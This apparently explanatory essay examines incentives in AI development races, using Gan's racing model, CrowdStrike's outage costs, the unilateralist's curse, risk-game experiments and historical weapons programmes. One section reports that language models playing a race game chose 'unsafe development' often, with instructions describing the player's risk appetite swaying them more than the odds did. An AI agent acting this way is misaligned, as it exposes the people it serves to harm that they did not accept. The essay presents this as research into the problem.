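The 37 months comes from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the second row. None of these figures is a forecast, and those in the first row are inputs. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50 percent and sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories choose it. The other rows follow from those assumptions.

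The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, 91 percent of that reduction. But if the laboratories already count all the danger they add, removing the contest supplies only the last 39 percent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of undercounting danger multiply each other. A laboratory that counts a third of the danger gives every private gain, including the prize, three times the weight relative to that danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

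That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. If that chance is below about 12 percent, the laboratories would spend more than half their computing power on capability research even with no prize for arriving first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, although he expects the risk from a full-speed takeoff to be higher. If the survey figures are right, the hazard externality and the wish for earlier profits are enough to produce the race.

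The common rule is also a modest standard, because it maximises only the laboratories' joint value. It leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill and the customers who would benefit from better AI.

### More laboratories, open research and lone restraint

In Gan's main scenario, each additional laboratory adds a competitor and reduces each one's share of the total loss. When there are two laboratories, they spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. When there are four or five, they spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, and face an 81 percent chance.

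These figures assume that, at a given pace, the industry is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five. Polborn's 2025 model gave the opposite result because each player in it can endanger everyone by itself, however many rivals it has. In Gan's main scenario, each laboratory contributes less to the danger as the field grows, so it has less reason to be careful.

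Open publication would remove both forces if every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once. Nobody could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each laboratory would still ignore the danger its research created for others, but it would also ignore the benefit others got from arriving sooner. These two omissions would cancel out, and the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories release their findings late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

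If one laboratory alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point reduction is only 27 percent of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone, but it is still large. In this model, a laboratory therefore can't excuse its own speed by claiming that its restraint would make no difference.

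Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory still gains as much from hurrying. Suppose the audits led every laboratory to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent. The laboratories would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for their customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4 percent. Gan doesn't model how well the audits themselves would work, so an auditor who persuaded a company to cancel a dangerous release could do more good than these figures imply.

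### What the CrowdStrike outage cost CrowdStrike

Gan's laboratories lose everything they have in a catastrophe, but after a survivable accident, the company responsible may lose very little. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted businesses around the world. A faulty AI agent installed by thousands of companies could spread damage in the same way, though AI didn't cause this outage. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) uses the outage to show how one firm's mistake can spread through its network of customers.

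Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated soon afterwards that the outage would cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion in direct losses. Health care and banking companies bore the largest shares.

CrowdStrike's own costs were far smaller. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026, lists $60.1 million in the financial year of the outage and $117.7 million in the next, net of insurance. CrowdStrike (2026) reports only $3.6 million more for the following six months, because the company recovered more than it spent in the second of those two quarters. The total is $181 million, about eleven days of the company's revenue in mid-2026 and about 3 percent of the Parametrix estimate.

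Both figures in this comparison are incomplete. The damage estimate leaves out losses to smaller companies, foreign companies and stranded passengers. CrowdStrike's figures leave out the sales it lost and the special terms it offered to keep customers, which the company expected to cost another $43 million, according to NBC Connecticut. Adding that sum brings CrowdStrike's share to about 4 percent.

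Lawsuits could still increase how much of the damage falls on CrowdStrike. By March 2026, a court had dismissed one claim by airline passengers and another by shareholders, and only the passengers were appealing. Delta Air Lines was still suing for an unspecified amount, and CrowdStrike wrote that it could not estimate what the remaining cases might cost. It had offered some customers small settlements, which its insurers would cover in full.

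The outage did no lasting harm to the company's growth either. In August 2026, CrowdStrike announced what its chief executive called the best quarter in its history, with customers more likely to stay than a year earlier. He credited rising concern about AI security, so the company might have grown even faster without the outage.

The deployer's own losses are a weak deterrent. Suppose a software company can save $5 million by skipping a test, at a 1 percent risk of an outage like CrowdStrike's. The company's expected loss is 1 percent of $181 million, or $1.8 million, so it skips the test, even though the expected loss to large American companies is $54 million.

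### The most a firm and its leaders can lose

CrowdStrike survived, but even a firm that fails can lose no more than it is worth, so damage beyond that amount doesn't add to its loss. The table shows this limit for a firm worth $50 billion, assuming it must pay for all the damage it causes.

| Total damage | The most the firm can lose | Share of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
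| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 5% |
| $10 trillion | $50 billion | 0.5% |

In the inequality p × H > q × V, the firm's loss H is capped at 50, while the prize V can be many times what the firm is worth today. If racing raises the firm's chance of winning a prize of 500 by 10 percentage points, the expected gain is 50. The expected loss from an accident is less than that unless racing is certain to cause one. In practice, courts would collect less than the table assumes, which weakens the deterrent further.

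The people who decide to deploy a system may lose less than the firm. CrowdStrike has agreed to cover its directors and some of its executives for legal costs, judgments and settlements arising from their work, and it has insurance that would repay part of the cost. A chief executive may lose their job and the value of some shares, but would rarely pay for the damage personally.

A lethal pathogen or an uncontrolled superintelligence can kill a firm's executives and their families along with everyone else, which gives the executives a reason for caution that no insurance removes. They therefore have the most to fear personally from the worst disasters, which the firm's finances do the least to deter. They have much less to fear from a long blackout or a wave of fraud.

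In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. Among other questions, they asked how vulnerable AI developers and other groups were, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

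The typical rating was 3 to 4 for AI developers and 4 to 5 for AI users and the general public. Companies that provide computing power and data received a 2 for most risks. Saeri and colleagues attribute the developers' rating to lawsuits, damaged reputations and action by regulators, while users and the public suffer the harm directly. A developer's exposure therefore depends heavily on how courts, customers and governments react. The experts also gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility, so those best placed to prevent harm are less exposed to it than the public. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, which means taking more risk because others bear the harm.

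The experts rated how badly AI risks in general could hurt a developer, including harm from other companies' systems. Their ratings therefore don't isolate the harm that returns to the company that caused an accident, and a rating of 3 doesn't mean that developers bear three-fifths of the damage. The experts also agreed much less in the middle of the scale, reaching consensus by the study's standard on 81 percent of the ratings of 5 but only 14 percent of the ratings of 3. The study supports the claim that developers are less exposed than the public more strongly than it supports any estimate of the difference.

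### What a state loses

A state bears its citizens' losses as well as its own. CrowdStrike's update cost large American companies $5.4 billion, and CrowdStrike bore almost none of that loss, but all of it fell on the American economy. A government that cared about national income would have had far more reason than CrowdStrike to test the update before releasing it.

A high share of the damage doesn't guarantee a strong deterrent, because restraint depends on the size of the loss. For the United States, $5.4 billion is about 0.02 percent of a year's economic output. A government that hoped AI would add even 1 percent to output could accept an outage of that size every month and still expect a net gain.

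The World Health Organization estimated that there were 14.9 million more deaths than normal worldwide in 2020 and 2021, including those the Covid-19 pandemic caused indirectly. About 930,000 of them, or 6 percent, were in the United States. India had the highest estimate, 4.7 million, or just under a third of the total, though its government disputed the figure. A state that released a comparable pathogen would therefore inflict most of the deaths on other countries, but losing 930,000 of its own people would still be a national disaster.

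The economic losses were also uneven. World output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, but Britain's fell by about 10 percent while China's grew by about 2 percent. The differences depended heavily on how far the virus spread in each country, how governments responded and what each economy produced. Losses from the next pandemic could fall quite differently across countries, so a government can't know in advance how large its share would be.

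The extension of Tan's model to unequal losses showed that even a large loss deters a state less if its rival is about to expose it to a similar loss. A loss also restrains a state only if its government cares about it. Voters can remove leaders after a disaster, and even without elections, a government that depends on tax revenue and a healthy army has reasons to protect its people. But leaders who expect to stay in power and have the best protection may give less weight to ordinary citizens' losses, much as a company does with its customers' losses.

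### Exposure as something a racer can change

The amount of harm that returns to a deployer also depends on how heavily it relies on AI. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues rated the information, finance and national security sectors as the most vulnerable, and gave lower ratings to sectors that use less AI, such as agriculture, manufacturing and hospitality. By the same logic, a country whose hospitals and power stations can still run on manual controls would lose less in an AI failure than one that has automated them. Its government could therefore take more risks than a more digitised rival's, although the country would also have less AI in use to benefit from.

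Preparation has a similar effect. Jackson argues that countries and firms should treat the ability to absorb AI incidents as a competitive advantage. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, and thinks the long-run winner will be whoever keeps the most benefit after subtracting the losses they cause. This may not be the first to develop advanced AI. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but loses 5 percent less to accidents, and eventually overtakes the leader.

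Jackson's argument is strong only where accidents consume most of the benefits of AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts five years after the leader. If the leader loses 90 a year to accidents and the runner-up loses 85.5, the leader keeps 10 and the runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up catches up in total benefits about eleven years after it starts. If the leader loses only 20 a year and the runner-up loses 19, they keep 80 and 81, and catching up takes 400 years.

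Jackson writes about strategy and doesn't ask how resilience affects deterrence, but his argument implies that resilience can weaken it. A state that can restore its power grid in a day has less to fear from a dangerous grid controller than one that would need a month. Suppose racing brings a state an expected gain of 20 but adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a disaster in which it would lose 500. The expected loss is 25, so the state holds back. If better preparation reduces the loss from the disaster to 250, the expected loss falls to 12.5 and the state races. Other countries, which may be no better prepared than before, then face a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

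The same preparation can also weaken the motive for racing. If a resilient latecomer can overtake the leader, coming second is less bad. Suppose the expected gain in the example came from raising the chance of winning a prize worth 100 by 20 percentage points. If resilience halves the value of coming first, the expected gain falls to 10, which is less than 12.5, and the state holds back again. So resilience encourages recklessness when it mainly protects a racer from its own accidents, but discourages it when it mainly makes coming second less bad.

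No racer can protect itself completely, because accidents spread through shared networks. Jackson recalls a worry in the years after the September 11, 2001 attacks that businesses would not pay to protect themselves if less careful partners could still pass harm on to them. He proposes barriers that stop failures from spreading, such as limits on how fast an AI agent can act, manual backups, and ways to shut down one faulty system without closing a whole data centre. These barriers reduce harm to other people as well as the harm that returns to the deployer.

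Jackson also finds that most AI incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mainly hurt the people or organisations that caused them. The deployer may therefore already bear most of the damage from small accidents. He expects this to change as incidents grow and spread, with the harm reaching firms through liability and states through diplomatic or economic fallout. Governments don't yet seem to plan for resilience as a way to win. The American and Chinese AI strategies he reviews include measures against AI risk, but neither treats a country's ability to withstand accidents as an advantage.

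## Whether decision makers see the danger and hold back

A deployer that would suffer badly from its own system has no reason to hold back unless it expects the loss. In the inequality p × H > q × V, the deployer relies on its own estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. Some developers will be too cautious and others too bold, but these honest errors don't cancel out when any one developer can release a dangerous system without the others' consent.

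### Why the most optimistic actor decides

Suppose five firms could each release the same AI system, and all five care only about the common good. The system would bring the world a benefit of 4 and do harm of 5, so releasing it would be a mistake. Each firm knows the benefit but has to estimate the harm, and their estimates are 3.6, 4.4, 5.1, 5.5 and 6.4. The average estimate is correct, and four of the firms hold back, but the firm that estimates the harm at 3.6 releases the system because it believes the benefit is greater.

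Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. In their model, each actor's estimate equals the truth plus a random error. If the errors in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each firm has a 16 percent chance of estimating the harm at below 4. If the firms judge independently, the chance that at least one of N firms estimates it at below 4 is 1 − 0.84^N.

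| Firms able to release the system | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The lowest of five such estimates averages about 3.8, well below the true harm of 5. So the curse can occur even when decision makers are neither greedy nor generally optimistic.

The same arithmetic applies to selfish firms if 4 and 5 are the releasing firm's own gain and loss. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. If a race makes beating a rival worth another 0.5 to each firm, a firm releases the system whenever it estimates its loss at less than 4.5. The chance that at least one of five firms releases it then rises from 58 to 84 percent, even though a firm that does so still loses more than it gains.

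These figures overstate the danger if the firms tend to make the same mistakes. Five firms that all relied on one flawed safety test would all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of a release would stay at 16 percent. AI developers read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap somewhat.

Actors who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it by pooling their evidence or taking a vote, which in the example would go four to one against release. They can also demand a wider margin before acting alone. In one calculation by Bostrom and colleagues, where a project is as likely to be good as bad, each of four actors should go ahead only if its estimate is a standard deviation above the break-even point. However, this advice is for actors with a common goal. A selfish firm that demands a wider margin falls behind any rival that doesn't.

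Critics object that many valuable advances came from people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their advice would have improved history, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession in a reply. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. The objection concerns how often people should defer to others, and doesn't change the calculation of who acts when the harm is real.

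The curse can also prevent restraint. If a pause requires every developer's consent, the developer that values it least decides whether it happens. If five developers would each gain 1 from a pause, and their estimates of that gain have the same distribution of errors as before, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one refuses.

A decision maker can also misjudge the rival. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an enormously powerful chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out because he thought German scientists were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat saw the weapon's danger from the start, but his fear of the rival outweighed it, much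 as the saviour premium outweighs fear of disaster in Tan's model.

### Restraint when everyone knows the odds

Controlled experiments can remove these errors by telling people exactly how likely a disaster is. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) asked whether people would then pay to prevent it. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a person could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone learned what the others had given in the previous round. If the group collected €120, it prevented the disaster and its members kept whatever they had not given. If it fell short, they lost their remaining savings with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version of the game.

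An equal split of the target costs each person €20. The table compares what each person can expect to keep if everyone gives €20 and if nobody gives anything.

| Chance of losing the savings if the group falls short | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

When the risk is 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt, in which a person does better by giving €20 if the others give their shares and by giving nothing if they give nothing. When the risk is 10 percent, the group is better off accepting it, so missing the target doesn't mean that people overlooked the danger.

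Contributions were higher when the risk was high, but even at a 90 percent risk only about half of the groups reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated this version of the game. Most groups in the original experiment missed the target by a small margin, as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes. Their members therefore paid most of the cost of prevention and still faced the loss.

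This experiment is good evidence that a known, shared harm makes people more willing to sacrifice, but that the harm alone doesn't ensure they coordinate. Its players had it easier than AI developers in some ways. They knew the odds and the target, they could see one another's contributions, and whoever gave least gained only the money they saved. But nobody risked more than €40, and people might try harder to coordinate if their lives were at stake.

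Practice might help too. Anna Dreber, a Harvard researcher who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn to do better by playing again. AI developers could similarly learn from blackouts or small outbreaks, but not from a disaster that nobody survives.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's groups knew that €120 would keep them safe, but nobody knows what level of AI capability would cause a disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined this kind of ignorance with a model and an experiment. When players knew the threshold for disaster, fear of crossing it made cooperation almost certain. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do made little difference. But when players were uncertain where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma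 again and cooperation collapsed.

An invented example shows why the two kinds of uncertainty have such different effects. Ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 1 per unit, and every country loses 15 if their total cuts fall short of a threshold. The table shows what happens when the countries have agreed to cut just enough to be safe and one considers making no cuts.

| What the countries know | What the country saves | What it can expect to lose |
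|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 100 and the loss is 15 | 10 | 15 |
| The threshold is 100, and the loss is equally likely to be 12 or 18 | 10 | 15 |
| The threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120, and the loss is 15 | 12 | 4.5 |

In the first two rows, every country's contribution is essential, so each has a selfish reason to make it. In the third row, the ten countries have to cut 12 units each, or 120 in total, to be sure of safety. If one drops out, the total falls to 108, which is still enough 70 percent of the time. That country saves 12 and takes on an expected loss of only 4.5. All ten countries reason the same way, so they make no cuts and lose 15 each, although they would have given up only 12 each under full cooperation.

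Uncertainty about the threshold weakens restraint most when the harm is survivable, as with a series of blackouts or a limited outbreak. It matters less if the disaster is bad enough. If each country would lose 50 instead of 15, the country that drops out in the third row can expect to lose 15 to save 12, so cooperation can hold. Polborn's players, who don't know their threshold either, can also hold back if they value the prize little enough compared with survival.

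For AI, this means that evidence about which systems would cause a disaster may encourage cooperation more than warnings about how terrible the disaster would be. A developer can believe that a sufficiently advanced system would be catastrophic and still think that its next model is probably safe, because each small step seems to add little danger. The experiment may understate the difficulty, because its players at least knew the range in which the threshold lay.

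### A race in which only the winner is at risk

The climate experiments involve shared harm but no race. The two-company game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a race in which each player's risk is private. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moves it one and a half. The table shows what each player earns in a round, with the row player's earnings listed first.

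| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Play unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company that has gone furthest wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are tied.

Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned. The risk rises in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development. If the maximum risk is 90 percent, a winner who was unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 30 percent chance of a setback. The researchers, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, told different groups that the maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, so players knew the risk they were taking.

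The risk should make a large difference to two players who both play unsafe in every round. In a nine-round race, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 when it is 60 percent and 7 when it is 90 percent, compared with 59 if both always play safe.

People responded much less than one might expect from these figures. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The drop was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not after the researchers controlled for players' backgrounds. They had also added the 10 percent version later, with a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the group facing a maximum of 60 percent.

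Under the rules, players have good reason to take some risk even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90 percent. One unsafe step in nine rounds is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe. That step carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both play safe. A high maximum therefore deters constant unsafe play much more than it deters the single unsafe step needed to win. The loser runs no risk of a setback, however many unsafe steps it took.

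The experiment is useful for studying private harm in a close contest, but it is a poor test of whether people ignore danger, because many players may have understood the risk and judged that some of it was worth taking. The stakes were also small, with a prize of £2 and a maximum total bonus of £5 per participant.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the game with language models as players (*Humans Are More Diverse*). The table gives the share of unsafe choices for five models, with 20 players at each level of risk, and for people. The human figures leave out the first round.

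| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, while the two GPT models barely changed. Claude Opus 5 reacted more sharply than any of them, almost always choosing unsafe development when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because it was playing against a copy of itself, both players followed this pattern and came close to the best joint result.

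A second set of races had three, four or five companies, all run by copies of one model. GPT-5 nano chose unsafe development 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4 nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model became clearly more careful when the maximum risk was higher. These results are weak evidence about whether crowded races are more dangerous, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies, and because adding a company also changed the payoffs in each round and lengthened the instructions.

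A model may choose carefully without having recognised the danger. Pham and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't in the table, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a choice would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

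Instructions affected most models' choices much more than the odds did. When the researchers described a company's executive as highly willing to take risks instead of highly cautious, the models chose unsafely 51 to 98 percentage points more often. But people's attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how often they played unsafe, so these results are weak evidence about how human executives would behave. They matter more directly if companies let AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, because a line in an agent's instructions could affect its decisions more than the actual level of danger does.

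### What advisers recommend in a crisis

Real governments would have to decide without being told the probability of disaster. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises come closer to this by asking people to advise an American president during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario. Participants first learn from intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company believes it has reached AGI and wants the government's support.

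Participants who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those who put more weight on safety were more willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

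These recommendations follow the inequality closely. Participants who saw a large first-mover advantage (a high V) leaned towards racing, while those who saw a serious danger (a high H) leaned towards restraint. They had all received the same scenario, so they disagreed because they interpreted it differently.

The exercises can't show that these beliefs caused the recommendations, because the beliefs weren't randomly assigned. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect a large first-mover advantage and favour a tough response. Participants also faced no consequences if they were wrong. The exercises are more informative about what advisers would want to know. Participants had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting lead.

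### Accepting the risk knowingly

Better information about the danger would restrain only decision makers who would hold back if they saw it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that some actors may knowingly accept a risk of their own death. He first estimated about a 5 percent chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

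A person can accept such a risk without making a mistake or wanting to die. Suppose a chief executive values winning the race a tenth as much as staying alive, and racing would raise the chance of winning by 50 percentage points. The executive would then accept an increase of up to 5 percentage points in the risk of death. People take smaller risks with their lives for money or glory in mountaineering and war, and the founder of a company that might transform the world could see a much larger prize.

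Suppose an executive would accept up to a 5 percent added risk of their own death to win the race. If the same disaster would kill everyone, a 5 percent risk amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, but the executive counts only their own. Experiments with a £2 prize can't show how many leaders would make this choice. A more accurate forecast would stop this executive only if it put the added risk above 5 percent. Halving the value of winning would lower that limit to 2.5 percent, even if the executive's view of the danger stayed the same.

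## What states did when their own technologies harmed them

History is better evidence of how governments weigh national power against their own people's lives than games played for small cash prizes. Biological weapons, nuclear tests, anti-satellite missiles and malware have all harmed, or threatened to harm, the states responsible for them. Most of this harm did not depend on an enemy's decision, unlike the retaliation in Tan's contrast between AGI and nuclear deterrence. If such harm restrains states, leaders who knew about it should have changed course, and other motives should not explain the change equally well.

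### The American decision to give up biological weapons

In November 1969, the United States renounced biological weapons, limited its biological research to defence and began planning the disposal of its stocks. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, President Richard Nixon (1969) said such weapons have "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. A global epidemic would reach the United States too, so his stated reason includes harm that returns to the deployer, although he didn't single out the danger to Americans.

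Nixon was more lenient about chemical weapons than biological ones. He promised only that the United States would not use chemical weapons first, which left it free to keep them for retaliation. Chemicals can't multiply or spread from person to person as an infection can, so the difference in policy suggests that fear of uncontrolled spread influenced him.

Other decisions fit that explanation less well. Nixon kept chemical weapons even though they had already done visible harm at home. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died in Utah near an Army proving ground that had just tested a nerve agent. In February 1970, Nixon gave up toxins, which are poisons produced by living things, although they don't spread between people. He also gave up more than 200 pounds of anthrax, a disease that people almost never catch from one another.

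*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects declassified documents showing officials' other concerns. The Vietnam War was fuelling public criticism of the weapons, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected the criticism to grow. The biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited use. Nixon's science adviser wanted any decision to end the programme to be widely publicised, to overcome public cynicism. By November, Laird favoured keeping only defensive research.

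A country with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones. Their low military value, public pressure and the fear of an epidemic were all reasons to give them up, so we can't tell from the documents whether fear of an epidemic would have been enough by itself. The United States also didn't give them up completely. Congress learned in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order.

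### The Soviet programme before and after Sverdlovsk

In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons as it began a massive expansion of its own programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, calls the programme by far the largest any country has undertaken. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that Soviet leaders hid much of the new work inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with about 40 research and production sites.

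In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), a study in *Science*, found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

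The harm was private, since Soviet citizens died and the country's rivals lost nothing. Private harm should deter a state more strongly than harm shared with rivals, but the programme continued.

Boris Yeltsin, the former Communist Party leader of the Sverdlovsk region, said in an interview covered by the Los Angeles Times (1992) that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had privately admitted that the military caused the outbreak. He said he complained to the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, who told the defence minister to shut the facilities down. Yeltsin said he later learned that the laboratories had moved to another region and continued their work.

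Bozheyeva and colleagues similarly report that the accident forced the Sverdlovsk institute to cut back its anthrax work. Between 1984 and 1987, core staff and equipment moved to a new Biopreparat site near Stepnogorsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The site employed 350 people in 1984 and about 800 by 1991. It was on the open steppe, 14 kilometres from the nearest city, so another leak would probably have endangered fewer people. The move also gave the work a civilian cover, which may have mattered more to the officials who ordered it.

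Secrecy also kept some leaders from finding out about the harm, so they could learn little from it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes a December 1989 memo that recorded a decision to keep saying the outbreak had natural causes. The next month, the Foreign Ministry proposed telling Western governments that an investigation was under way. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that there had been no accident, and the ministry backed down. In May 1990, the Politburo member who oversaw military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another as well as to the world.

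The Soviets may also have believed that the United States was still making biological weapons. In the late 1960s, the American government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign a terrible mistake because it may have strengthened Soviet suspicions. Wampler suggests that the discovery of the CIA's stock in 1975 probably contributed too, but the Soviet expansion had already begun by then. Leitenberg and Zilinskas couldn't establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it planned to use them against.

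If fear of the United States drove the programme, the case resembles a stag hunt in which one side holds back and the other doesn't believe that it has. The 1972 convention gave the Soviets little reassurance because it didn't provide for inspections. Governments spent years negotiating an addition to monitor compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that anyone could verify the ban.

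### Fallout and the move underground

Open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout over the testing countries' own people. The United States exploded about 100 devices above the Nevada desert between 1951 and 1962, and set off its largest bombs in the Pacific. A 1954 test at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and reached American servicemen. Soviet tests exposed villagers in Kazakhstan to fallout.

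Much of the harm was slow to appear. The US National Cancer Institute later estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer among Americans (range 11,300 to 212,000). Officials at the time didn't have this estimate, but they measured fallout in populated areas while assuring residents that they were safe. By the early 1960s, scientists in St. Louis had found rising levels of radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth, years before any resulting cancers would appear.

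The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed. Fallout was no less dangerous in 1961 than in 1958, so the three governments' knowledge that it could harm their own people can't by itself explain why they stopped, started again and then agreed to stop in 1963.

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a televised address, President John Kennedy said it would reduce tension with the Soviet Union, free the world from the dangers of fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and slow the arms race in a way that benefited American security. He spoke of cancer and leukaemia in future generations, so harm returning to the countries that tested was an explicit part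 of his case. But the Cuban missile crisis nine months earlier had also given both sides a strong reason to reduce tension.

Underground tests remained legal. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand of them after 1963, which let both keep improving their weapons while exposing far fewer of their people to fallout. The treaty left out underground tests partly because a ban on them was harder to verify. Each side could detect open-air explosions from a distance, but they couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes.

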